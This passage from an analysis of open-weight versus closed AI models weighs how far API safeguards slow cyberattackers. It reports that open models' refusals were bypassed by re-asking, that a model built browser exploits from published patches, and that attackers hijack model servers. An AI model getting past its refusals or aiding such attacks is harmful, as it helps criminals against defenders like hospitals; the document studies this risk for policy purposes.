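None of these controls work against an attacker who downloads a model. The proposer, target and judge can all run on the attacker's own machines, where no provider can log the calls or close the account. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) stresses that once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies or add safeguards to them.

Refusal training stays in an open model's weights, but users can often remove it easily. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports little resistance from two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, when researchers tested them on cyberattacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got past its refusals by asking a few more times.

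An attacker with such a model hardly needs to search for jailbreaks. The loop is still useful for improving an output, such as a phishing message or malware, until it works. Much of that work does not require a strong model. The detector-guided paraphrasing described earlier used Llama 3 8B. Compressed to four bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. The PROMPTSTEAL malware already gets its commands from an open model.

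For harder tasks, the attacker gives up whatever closed models can do that open ones cannot.

### How large the gap is

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this loss as a time lag. He took the best open model's score on an index of general ability and found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research group, made a similar comparison with its own index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, repeated it for cybersecurity alone. AISI ran its own cybersecurity tests, which covered both single skills and long attacks against simulated networks. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

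| Source | What it measured | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Single cybersecurity skills | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
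| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Raschka's figure of 93 days is the time since closed models first reached the ability that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, offers today. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it has grown by a day each day since. The 64 days matter more to someone preparing for a new ability to spread, because that is how long the ability was available only in closed models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, but outside attackers cannot rent those.

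The cybersecurity figure may already be out of date. Barry's comparison dates from October, before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and used GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models scored 171. They add that some scores are based on only a few tests.

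The longer lag on private benchmarks is a reason to distrust the shorter estimates, because developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. An attacker's task is more like a private question that the model has never seen.

### Safeguards that buy time

On a pessimistic reading, API safeguards matter only for abilities that open models lack, and only until open models catch up. AISI describes this gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar help without safeguards.

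The value of the lag depends on how fast defenders work. A 64-day lag covers the whole period of danger for an organisation that fixes a newly discoverable weakness within two months, but less than a fifth of it for one that needs a year. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open releases, who makes the same point that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Supporters of open models reply that defenders use them too. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

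The lag of open models behind closed ones is also getting shorter. In AISI's internal tests through most of 2025, open models were 6 to 10 months behind on cybersecurity, and in its 2026 tests they were 4 to 7 months behind.

*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) provides the best direct evidence for the pessimistic reading. Software developers often publish a security fix before users receive it, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 did this for six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Without human input, it built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the researchers worked in an offline sandbox and could not repeat the result with Chrome.

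Since a program can check whether such an exploit works, an attacker with open weights has both a reliable score and complete privacy.

Better software can also make up for a weaker model. A model's harness is the software that gives it tools and manages its work. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo found that open models trailed Anthropic's Opus at finding harder bugs, but that a good harness closed most of the gap. Tests with a standard harness may therefore overstate the gap for an attacker who builds a better one.

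### What the gap still covers

On the more hopeful reading, a few months can separate a useful assistant from a dangerous one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a simulated network with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows the capabilities those safeguards are meant to restrict.

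Open models were much further from this when AISI tested them in mid-2026. On an easier simulated attack with 32 steps, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyberattacks at its release, but was significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. Stronger open models have appeared since, so both results describe an earlier gap.

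Hosting costs deter attackers less than one might expect. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the advertised prices of hosted services, however, and a company that hosts an open model can monitor its customers just as OpenAI can. Running a model privately costs more. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz, an investor. Even at four bits each, the parameters alone would fill 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

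A well-funded group can rent that much hardware, and a criminal can steal access to it. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* describes a campaign in which attackers searched for other organisations' poorly protected model servers, took them over and resold the access.

The trade in stolen keys suggests that many attackers still prefer closed models. Security Affairs' *Google* gives the example of Xanthorox, which was sold as a private AI for malware and phishing but ran on a mixture of commercial and open-source tools. If free models did everything criminals wanted, criminals would have less reason to pay rising prices for stolen Claude and Gemini accounts. But some buyers may only want cheap computing power or a coding assistant, so the prices are weak evidence that buyers want closed models for their extra ability.

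Another possibility is that attackers already have enough models and money. Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview and that little public harm had followed in more than a month. Lambert (2026) largely stands by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, but admits to being nervous. He notes that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. The Firefox attacker, for example, would still have to get people to visit the page.

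A month without reported breaches is weak evidence, since victims may take longer than that to discover or disclose one. GLM-5.3 also scores five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so we may not yet have seen what an open model as strong as Mythos Preview would do.

Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, offers a simpler explanation for the lack of obvious harm. Opportunistic criminals avoid extra work, and exploiting years-old flaws still earns them enough money. He expects them to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out the whole job.

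Controlling access to closed models therefore does little against phishing and disguised text, for which small open models are already good enough. It helps more against long attacks on well-defended networks, at least for some months after each new closed model appears. Blocking a task that a free model already does well annoys honest customers and barely hinders a determined attacker, so providers could reserve their strictest checks for abilities that open models still lack. They would have to update those checks whenever a stronger open model comes out.
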